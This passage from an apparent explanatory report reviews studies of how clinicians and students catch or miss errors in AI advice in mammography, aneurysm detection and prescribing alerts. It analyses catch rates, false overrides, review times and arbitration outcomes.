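The average change is positive as long as *q* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). The prescribing experiment gives values for both *G* and *L*. Suppose that the alerts are incorrect for 5 patients in every 100, and that students respond to them as they did in the experiment:

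| | Harmful drugs missed without alerts | Harmful drugs missed with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 95 patients with correct alerts | 46.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 patients with incorrect alerts | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| All 100 patients | 49.1 | 11.8 |

The alerts would prevent about three-quarters of the omission errors, but students would do worse on the five patients with incorrect alerts. Those five patients would account for a third of the remaining errors.

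If only omission errors count, the alerts would help on average unless they were wrong for more than 59% of patients. If leaving out a safe drug counts as equally bad, the limit falls to about 33%. These limits are rough, because students would probably respond differently to alerts that were wrong more or less often.

Two studies published in *Radiology* within a week of each other in July 2026 appeared to conflict. In one, an eye-tracking experiment, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. The other found that general radiologists, who do not specialise in breast imaging, detected more cancers with AI. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that both results are real and that the difference between them is explained by who was reading with the AI.

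Both results could be true of the same radiologist. The eye-tracking figure covers only the cancers that the AI missed, while the detection rate covers all the women screened. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 71% of cancers. With an AI system that flags 90% of cancers, the radiologist finds 85% of those it flags and 39% of those it misses. The radiologist's overall sensitivity would rise to about 80%, even though it fell sharply for the 10% of cancers that the AI missed.

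Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that 60 general radiologists detected 3.76 cancers per 1,000 scans before they had AI and 4.99 afterwards. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, but a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. The study's 35 breast specialists showed no statistically significant change in detection.

Some of the gain may have come from breast imaging experts, who could review a scan the AI had flagged as suspicious if the first radiologist did not recall the woman. The general radiologists knew about this extra review, which may have influenced their decisions. The study also had no data on interval cancers, so it could not count cancers that radiologists missed after the AI failed to flag them. The lead author works for DeepHealth, which sells the system.

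*Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, DeepHealth's conference abstract on what appears to be the same study, compares two periods. General radiologists read 235,272 scans without the system between September 2021 and May 2022, and 130,539 with it between August and December 2022. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between radiologists, but something else could have changed between the periods.

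The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden is stronger evidence of an average gain. According to Sánchez, it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading.

Accurate AI advice does not always improve reviewers' average performance. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little. If they dismissed correct suggestions, false overrides were a larger problem than automation bias.

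### Differences between these experiments and ordinary work

Wrong advice was much more common in these experiments than it is in most working systems. It affected 22% of the drafted messages, 30% of the mammograms in the second set, 43% of the X-ray sets and half of the patients for whom students had alerts. People may be less alert when they seldom see an error, so the experiments may overestimate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

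Other differences could make the estimates too low. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and most participants briefly used an unfamiliar system. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues received a $50 gift card for an online survey that took about 20 minutes. A doctor treating a real patient has more reason to be careful, can often ask a colleague, and may have learned which kinds of case the AI handles badly. But that doctor may also have little time to check the AI's advice because other patients are waiting.

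A catch rate also depends on which errors the reviewers face. Reviewers will catch a planted error more often if it is an obviously wrong diagnosis than if it is a plausible mistake. Real errors would be harder to catch if they fell on cases that people also find difficult, but in the X-ray experiment the AI's real errors fell on cases that people found easier than average. To estimate its reviewers' catch rate, an organisation therefore needs to know what kinds of mistake its own system makes.

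For these reasons, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will catch 33% of the mistakes in AI-drafted messages, as the doctors in the experiment did, but it has no good reason to assume they will catch most of them either. The doctors in the experiment were qualified to spot the mistakes and could edit each reply before sending it, yet 19 of the 20 sent at least one wrong reply.

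## Experiments that record or limit review time

Most experiments that give reviewers wrong AI advice record what the reviewers decided but not how closely they looked. A few researchers have also timed reviewers, tracked their eye movements or logged the documents they opened, and others have put reviewers under time pressure. These experiments test the assumption that people who spend less time on a case are more likely to get it wrong, which is the basis for using review time as evidence.

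### Eye movements on mammograms

In the eye-tracking experiment mentioned earlier, readers' sensitivity to cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, yet their behaviour hardly changed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examine 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many scans on which the software failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy scans.

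Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found about ten without AI and five or six with it, a relative drop in sensitivity of 45%. On these scans, readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a drop of only 6%.

Fixations also became slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, links this change to the missed cancers. But the abstract by Taib and colleagues and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, both link it to the AI's false alarms. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the false-alarm scans with AI and 21% without it, so if the abstract is right, shorter fixations accompanied better decisions on those scans.

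Reading time varied more with the number of AI marks on the scan. According to AuntMinnie, the median was 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more. A time log from this experiment would therefore partly reflect how many regions the software had marked.

All readers worked without AI first, so something else may have changed between the two rounds. With AI, they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had flagged, which would be unexpected if they were simply following its advice. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. In the signal detection model, a threshold change large enough to cut recalls of those healthy women from 79% to 61% would also cut sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, which is more than half of the observed drop.

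The AI may have caused some of that reluctance. The software marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. On one healthy scan, where the software marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but two did with it. The experiment was small and the readers had little experience of using AI, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary screening.

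### Less searching with better results

Radiologists can look at less of a scan without reading it any worse. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) reports on 12 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without AI. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
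| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Mean reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It rose significantly, while the changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could have been due to chance. The radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent an extra second on the lesion. Their total reading time stayed about the same, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this change.

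The average also hides differences between scans. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores seemed to help radiologists move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. Half the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Ordinary screening would therefore include far more low-scoring scans, and the same radiologists might average much less time per scan without reading any particular scan differently.

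This AI's advice was usually worth following. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, who pointed out that the software alone did better than the radiologists using it. A narrower search does little harm when the AI has marked the right place, but if it has missed the cancer, the radiologist has to find it in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

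Displaying AI output can also lengthen review. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, displaying the software's marks made readings longer, although readers found lesions sooner. Review times for two products may therefore differ because of what the AI displays, even if the reviewers are equally careful.

### Speed and experience

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, timed nine radiologists as they looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used AI for only some of the scans, so the AI readings did not always come second, whereas they did in the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues. The AI raised at least one false alarm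 on ten of the scans.

The table shows mean reading times for all scans. For the false alarms, it also shows how often radiologists rated the marked artery as certainly free of an aneurysm. Each group had three radiologists, who together gave 30 ratings of these arteries with AI and 30 without.

| Radiologists | Time without AI | Time with AI | Rated clear without AI | Rated clear with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
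| Inexperienced | 228 seconds | 164 seconds | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 157 seconds | 126 seconds | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 154 seconds | 118 seconds | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

AI cut the overall mean reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and each group's time by between a fifth and just over a quarter. But the false alarms significantly affected only the inexperienced group, which recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these findings with AI and 9 without. The very experienced radiologists saved almost as large a share of their time, and did not rate the false alarms as more suspicious with AI than without it. Dratsch and colleagues had found a similar difference between experience levels in a study of mammograms.

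The inexperienced group read faster with AI and found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which suggests they believed more false alarms, but the drop could have been chance.

The experiment did not test aneurysms that the AI had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might overlook. They may have saved some of the time by searching unmarked arteries less carefully. If so, the experiment could not have detected the harm.

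Among the nine radiologists, those with more experience tended to be faster and more accurate. Those who often gave unsure ratings tended to be slower and less accurate. An auditor who investigated the fastest readers first would therefore have started with some of the best ones. These correlations are rough because they come from only nine people, but they show that judging reviewers by their average speed can be misleading.

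### Drug references that students opened

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examines which drug-reference pages the 120 medical students in the earlier experiment opened. The page for the harmful drug contained enough information to identify the problem. The figures below differ slightly from the earlier ones because they exclude cases in which the researchers interrupted the students.

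| Alerts | Opened the harmful drug's page | Missed the problem after opening it | Missed the problem without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Incorrect | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the alerts were incorrect, students opened the harmful drug's page about a third as often as they did with no alerts. Those who opened it were much more likely to catch the problem. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that checking less caused more errors. However, students chose which pages to open, so some of the difference in how often they caught the problem may be due to their knowledge or diligence.

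Fewer page openings explain only part of the harm. Students with incorrect alerts missed 77% of the harmful drugs, compared with 47% for students with no alerts. If they had opened the page just as rarely but otherwise missed problems at the same rates as students with no alerts, they would have missed 54%. By this rough calculation, the fall in page openings accounts for about 7 of the 30 additional percentage points. Most of the rest came from students who did not open the page and were more likely to miss the problem than students with no alerts who also left it closed. Even among those who opened it, nearly half missed the problem, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

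Viewing time also differed only slightly. When students opened at least one page, those who missed the harmful drug spent 24.7% of their time on the reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds, so the gap there would be about 6 seconds. Students spent the smallest share of their time on the reference when the alerts were correct (18.2%, compared with 34% without alerts), but they also made the fewest errors then, so checking less did little harm.

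Based on median task times, students also spent less time on the reference per drug in the complicated cases, roughly 8 seconds compared with 18 in the simple cases. Yet they missed the harmful drug about equally often in both. They may have concentrated on the drugs most likely to cause trouble.

### Experiments that make people hurry

The experiments so far let people choose their own pace, so they can't show whether taking less time causes errors. Setting the pace tests this more directly. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes an experiment in which Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist read 12 scans at normal speed, which averaged about 10 minutes per scan, and 12 of similar difficulty in half that time.

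The number of major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60. Five of the 16 were on scans in the simplest category, so hurried radiologists made serious mistakes even on easy cases. The radiologists had no AI help, so the experiment does not show how a similar time limit would affect people reviewing AI output. The radiologists also could not save time on simple scans to spend on difficult ones, as they do in ordinary work.

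Five radiologists are too few to give a reliable estimate of the effect, and two of them made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin found many articles on the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. They accept such designs for pilot studies but object to using them to draw conclusions about all radiologists.

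Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on 28 pathology experts who had AI advice in a tumour-cell experiment. A countdown gave the experts 10 seconds for half of the 20 images in each round. The researchers counted a switch when an expert's unaided estimate was on one side of a 25% threshold and the expert then moved to the AI's side. The threshold matters for a type of DNA test.

| AI-aided estimates | No time limit | 10-second limit |
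|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 280 | 280 |
| Harmful switches | 19 | 19 |
| Average error after a harmful switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error in all estimates | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Across both conditions, 38 of the 560 estimates were harmful switches and 29 were helpful ones. The AI still reduced the average error overall. An estimate could become much more accurate without crossing the 25% threshold, and it would then not count as a helpful switch. The 7% rate of harmful switches is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong without the AI. The rate would be higher if it covered only the cases where a harmful switch was possible.

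People made 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit. Their errors after those switches were 8.4 points larger under the limit, but with so few switches and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the limit made people rely more on the AI is stronger. Average reliance, measured from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it fully), rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

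Relying more on the AI under the time limit may have been sensible. The limit raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but by only about half a point with it. A hurried expert who relies on a fairly accurate system may lose little accuracy on average, but becomes less able to correct the system when it is wrong.

The limit may not have been very strict. Pathologists usually make these estimates after a brief look, and Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on each one. A reviewer with 300 cases to finish in a day might behave differently from the participants in the experiment.

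### Comparing readers with themselves

Radiologists made more mistakes when they had to hurry, yet in the aneurysm experiment the faster readers tended to be more accurate. Both findings can be true of the same group of reviewers, as this invented example shows:

| Reviewer | Time at usual pace | Catch rate | Time when hurried | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60 seconds | 80% | 30 seconds | 60% |
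| New | 120 seconds | 55% | 60 seconds | 35% |

An experienced reviewer may work faster than a new one and still catch more errors, but each catches fewer when hurried. A log entry of 60 seconds could come from the experienced reviewer's normal check or the new reviewer's hurried one. Comparing each reviewer's hurried checks with their own normal ones shows the effect of spending less time, whereas comparing the two reviewers mostly measures skill.

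Comparisons of review time also need similar cases. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a one-page form and 3 minutes on a disputed benefit claim may have checked the form just as well. Difficult cases take longer and lead to more mistakes, so a comparison that ignores difficulty can make slow reviews look worse than fast ones.

Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London hospital, tried to deal with both problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes how he took 57 scans on which someone had missed a finding and matched each with a scan that the same person had read without error. The paired scans had the same body part, technique and medical purpose, and came from about the same time of day. Reporting took an average of 25.8 minutes for CT scans with a miss and 25.0 minutes for the matched scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0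 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is evidence against the idea that most misses come from unusually quick readings, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. There were only 27 CT misses, and times varied so much that readers could have averaged about eight minutes faster or nearly ten minutes slower on those scans. Lazic also analysed the two sets of scans as separate groups, although comparing each scan with its match would have removed more of the variation between readers. The times ran from opening the scan to authorising the report, so they included any interruptions.

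AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes a study in which radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Hurrying may explain part of the difference, but more scans also mean more chances for an error, so shifts with errors would be busier on average even if speed had no effect.

People also speed up as they work. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* re-examined earlier image-reading experiments. AuntMinnie reports that time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session in the four experiments that recorded it. In the three experiments with the longest sessions, readers also became less sensitive or more specific, possibly because they grew tired or adapted to an unusual set of cases. A fair comparison should therefore also match cases by their place in the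 session.

One way to combine these adjustments is to estimate how long a particular review should take:

expected time = average time × reviewer's usual pace × case's usual length

Suppose the average review takes 60 seconds and a skilled reviewer usually needs 70% of the average time. If a case takes most people half the average time, this reviewer's expected time is 60 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 seconds, so a 20-second review is unremarkable. If a case usually takes twice the average time, the expected time is 84 seconds, and there is good reason to check a 20-second review.

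A short review time is more likely to reflect an easy case if other reviewers are also quick on it, and more likely to reflect skill if the reviewer is usually fast and does well on cases with known answers. It is better evidence of a less thorough check if the reviewer has become much faster on similar cases, especially after the workload has grown. A speedup after the reviewer starts using an AI system is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be using good advice efficiently or may have stopped searching where the AI found nothing.

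A reviewer who takes a normal amount of time may still have checked poorly. Pesapane advises radiologists to learn to notice when they are reading faster, but readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues made one fewer fixation in half a minute, a difference they could hardly have noticed.

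## Second-reader and arbitration studies in breast screening

Double reading in breast screening can show whether a person's check of a case worked, whereas reading times and eye movements only show how the person checked it. The screening programme records two opinions and a final decision on each scan, and over the next two or three years doctors learn which women had cancer. When one of the opinions comes from an AI system, researchers can count how often people overrule it and how often they are right to do so.

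As in the German programme, the length of follow-up matters, because a missed cancer counts as a correct dismissal until someone diagnoses it.

### Second readers in Strasbourg

Sossavi and colleagues designed the French mammogram experiment described earlier to compare how radiologists check an AI's reading with how they check a colleague's. They chose mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system read the mammograms first. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers, who saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add new ones.

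For each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned about half the women to an AI first reading and the rest to a radiologist's. They separately randomized whether the second reader was told who the first reader was. All marks appeared as plain boxes so that their style would not reveal which came from the AI. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist.

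The four second readers judged both breasts of every woman, which gives 1,760 readings:

| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 38.5% |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 49.0% |
| Correctly found a cancer | 316 | 13 | 4.1% |
| Correctly cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 55 | 5.5% |

The first two rows combined give the catch rate of 48% reported earlier, and the last two give the false override rate of 5%. Second readers corrected false alarms somewhat more often than missed cancers, perhaps because false alarms are marked with a box and missed cancers are not. But with only 52 missed cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

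These counts don't fully match the rest of the paper. In the table, the two readers agreed on 1,479 of 1,760 readings (84.0%), but the paper reports 86.6%. The table also implies that first readers cleared 72% of healthy breasts, but an even mix of the AI, which cleared 71.5%, and the radiologists, who cleared 84.5%, should have cleared about 78%. The catch rate and false override rate are therefore approximate, although discrepancies of this size are too small to close the gap between them.

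### Stricter checks of the AI and worse final decisions

Second readers seem to have been stricter with the AI than with their colleagues, which on its face is the opposite of automation bias. Sossavi and colleagues found that, after controlling for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a radiologist's (odds ratio 2.14, uncertainty range 1.45 to 3.15). They attribute most of the difference to second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms.

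Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than radiologists' mistakes. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about small deposits and 21% of those about harmless masses. If radiologists seldom raise false alarms about large deposits, their errors would be harder to correct, even for a second reader who was equally suspicious of the AI and radiologists. The statistical model adjusts for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was.

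Telling second readers who had read first is a cleaner test of their attitude, because it changes what they know without changing the scan. Sossavi and colleagues define the correction rate as the proportion of cases in which the second reader corrected a first reader's error. It was 19.1% when second readers knew who had read first and 13.6% when they didn't. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

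Both correction rates are probably shares of all the women's scans, including those with no error to correct. The rates and the published significance test fit 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440, and four readers each judging half of the 220 women would produce groups of that size. The rates can't be shares of the wrong readings alone, because second readers corrected 48% of those.

The comparison combines cases in which second readers were told that the first reader was an AI with cases in which they were told it was a colleague. It shows that naming the first reader led to more corrections, but not whether naming the AI had a larger effect than naming a radiologist. The paper's abstract describes the result as the effect of disclosing that the first reader was an AI.

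Despite the stricter checks, final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first:

| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Final accuracy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The second readers raised accuracy by nearly seven percentage points when the AI read first and by half a point when a radiologist did. By that measure, their review contributed far more after an AI reading, because the AI had made more mistakes. But they left many of those mistakes uncorrected, and the women would have been better off with two radiologists.

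None of these rates would apply to ordinary screening. If six breasts in every 1,000 had cancer, readers behaving as they did in Strasbourg would recall 208 per 1,000 after an AI first reading and 168 after a radiologist's. Two London screening centres recalled about 42 women per 1,000. The Strasbourg readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and people also read differently when they expect many cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 34% of the mammograms in routine screening, but radiologists who read the same mammograms together in a study flagged 59%. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more reliable, since both were tested under the same unusual conditions. Hera-MI, which makes the AI system, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

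### Correct warnings that second readers dismissed

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. If the AI and the radiologists each marked about half of the 316 correctly found cancers, second readers rejected 13 of roughly 158 correct AI marks and none of a similar number from radiologists. Keeping those 13 would have raised the final sensitivity after an AI first reading from 85.2% to about 92%, slightly above the figure for a radiologist's first reading.

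In six of the 13 cases, the second reader didn't know that the marks came from an AI, so distrust of AI could explain those dismissals only if the reader had guessed. Some may have, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. The tumours were also hard to see, mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Second readers might have dismissed them even if a radiologist had marked them. The experiment cannot show whether distrust or the difficulty of seeing the tumours led to the dismissals, because there were so few cases and several readers may have dismissed the same tumour.

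### Arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues studied a much larger and more typical group of women. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and, after exclusions, ran two versions of the screening process for each of the remaining 45,602. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google.

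Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers made a fresh decision. The 22 accredited readers, only one of whom had used AI before, arbitrated 8,732 times. In the AI arm, each pair saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's marks and any previous mammograms the woman had. The scans were several years old, so the decisions did not affect anyone's care.

The scans were old enough that the researchers also knew about every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The table shows the share of each type of cancer that readers flagged. Before arbitration, a cancer counts as flagged if either reader wanted to recall the woman.

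| | AI arm before arbitration | AI arm after | Human arm before arbitration | Human arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

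Arbitration spared healthy women unnecessary tests, as intended, but it also removed most of the AI's early warnings of cancer. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the human arm had flagged 51. Arbitrators kept 31 of the AI arm's flags and 21 of the human arm's, so the AI arm's lead shrank from about 73 cancers to 10.

Simulations that leave out the arbitrators don't show this loss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of 115,973 women at five screening services, replacing the second reader with the same AI raised cancer detection by at least 17.7% in a calculation that involved no new arbitration decisions. When people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could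 easily be due to chance.

Arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recalls of 93 women. The paper gives the AI's own sensitivity for each type of cancer, which makes it possible to estimate how many correct recalls there were to overrule:

| Women the AI wanted to recall | Number | Overruled by arbitrators | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
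| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Cancer found at the next round | about 68 | 52 | 76% |

Across all cancers, arbitrators overruled 74% of the AI's wrong recalls and about 21% of its correct ones, so arbitration was a substantive check. But this result depends on cancers that the original readers had also found. When the original screening had missed the cancer, arbitrators overruled the AI about as often as they did for healthy women, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing correct recalls of these cancers from wrong recalls.

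This is partly because a cancer counts as an interval or next-round cancer only if the original screening did not lead to a diagnosis. Many of these cancers were presumably very hard for people to see, so it is not surprising that another pair of people rejected them too. But an AI reader could also add the most in these cases, and giving people the final decision limits its contribution to findings that people can confirm.

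### The case for the arbitrators

Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI in the 93 cases. Both work for Google, which made the AI. Many of those decisions look more reasonable given what the arbitrators saw.

Warren and colleagues knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, only the cancer in 24, and both the cancer and at least one cancer-free spot in 20. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located one but missed another. Arbitrators who rejected a mark on healthy tissue had assessed that tissue correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere.

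Recalling such a woman might still have helped her. In the companion study, the AI flagged a quarter of interval cancers, marking the correct breast in 88% of those cases but the precise lesion in only 58%. Further tests on the correct breast could have revealed a cancer near the marked spot, or they could have shown that the marked spot was harmless and falsely reassured the woman.

Wrongly placed marks don't seem to explain most of the lost warnings. The AI's published sensitivity for individual lesions suggests that it correctly located roughly 57 of the interval and next-round cancers. Arbitrators overruled between 35 and 48 of those (about 60% to 85%), compared with 74% for healthy women. The range depends on how many of the correctly placed marks they rejected belonged to cancers found at the original screening.

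The arbitrators could also check whether a suspicious area had changed since the last screening, while the AI analysed only the new images. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers reported that the earlier mammograms had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them. An area that looks the same after three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also show little change.

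False marks may have distracted the readers as well. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. The AI did not score how suspicious a marked area was, so a strong warning looked the same as a weak one. Arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of these cases, compared with 48% of all cases they arbitrated in the AI arm.

If the arbitrators had let all the AI's recalls stand, they would have recalled the 93 women with cancer but also 2,307 without it, or about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer. Under their actual decisions, the AI arm recalled about four healthy women for each woman with cancer. The arbitrators were applying roughly the standard that British screening already uses, though someone who thinks early detection is worth 25 false alarms could criticise them for being too strict.

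Panels disagree even when no AI is involved. The new arbitrators cleared about 26 women in the human arm, and about 24 in the AI arm, whose cancers the original programme had found. Any arbitration panel will therefore dismiss some correct warnings that another panel would have upheld.

### Justified overrides that still lose cancers

The London arbitrators overruled about two-thirds of the AI's recalls, and 96% of the women they cleared this way had no cancer. An auditor who rechecked only those overrides would find few errors. But the other 4% accounted for about three-quarters of the AI's correct early warnings.

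Both results follow from how rare cancer is. Excluding cancers that the original screening found, only about one in 31 of the AI's recalls was right. A panel that overruled all of those recalls without looking would be correct about 97% of the time. A panel could therefore have a high override rate, and a high share of justified overrides, whether it scrutinised the recalls carefully or could hardly recognise a correct warning.

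The readers' comments suggest that they paid attention to the AI but were wary of it, rather than rejecting it outright. Of the 21 who answered a survey after the study, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more than that and one did not trust it at all. Twelve said it marked too many calcium deposits, and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images were available. These complaints are specific, and the second describes a real limitation of the software. But a reader who has learned that the AI often marks too many calcium deposits may also dismiss the occasional one that does signal cancer.

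The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as an extra reader for nearly 55,000 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers worried that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it flagged a scan by mistake and too seldom when it was right. If so, reviewers in the same programme can trust an AI both too much and too little, and advising them to be more sceptical would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

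### Warnings that only the AI raised

The London researchers reran old cases. Two other programmes sent AI warnings to people during live screening, after two human readers had given their opinions.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe the first, which covered 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Routine double reading found 106 cancers. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall, and two or three senior readers looked at each of these cases again. Their instructions were to recall women even for subtle changes. They recalled 55, or 4.1%, and 11 of those had cancer.

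A member of the study team timed these reviews with a stopwatch. The readers finished 63% of them within 30 seconds, and those reviews led to seven recalls and three cancer detections. Most of the rejected warnings had a recorded reason. In 54% of them, the images showed no notable change from earlier mammograms, and in 30% the marked area had harmless features. The readers evidently looked at the images, since they compared them with earlier ones and described what they saw.

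Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 rejected warnings were correct, because de Vries and colleagues had no data on interval cancers when they published their results in March 2026. The German data on rejected safety-net alerts have the same gap. The 11 cancers show that the extra review was useful, but they aren't enough to calculate a false override rate.

The second programme was German and included 15,356 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, sent a scan to the consensus conference if either human reader found it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest risk score. The AI score added 861 scans to the 1,403 that the readers had chosen. The conferences recalled 149 of the additional women and found 10 cancers.

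The German conferences overruled about 83% of the warnings that came only from the AI, while the Scottish panels overruled 96%. The German conferences found 12 cancers per 1,000 such warnings, compared with 8 in Scotland, but with so few cancers the difference could be due to chance. The programmes also used different AI systems with different thresholds, so their override rates are not directly comparable.

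Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the conference recommended no further tests. An AI warning that the conference wrongly dismissed would therefore count as a false alarm. Under this rule, screening with two readers and the AI has a sensitivity of 100%, because only the cancers it found are counted.

### The extra work of arbitration

An AI second reader reduces screening readings but creates more disagreements for people to settle. In the companion study, replacing one reader with the AI reduced screening readings by 46.4% (from 249,916 to 133,943) and increased arbitration readings by 60.3% (from 7,740 to 12,408). Estimated total reading time fell by 32.1%.

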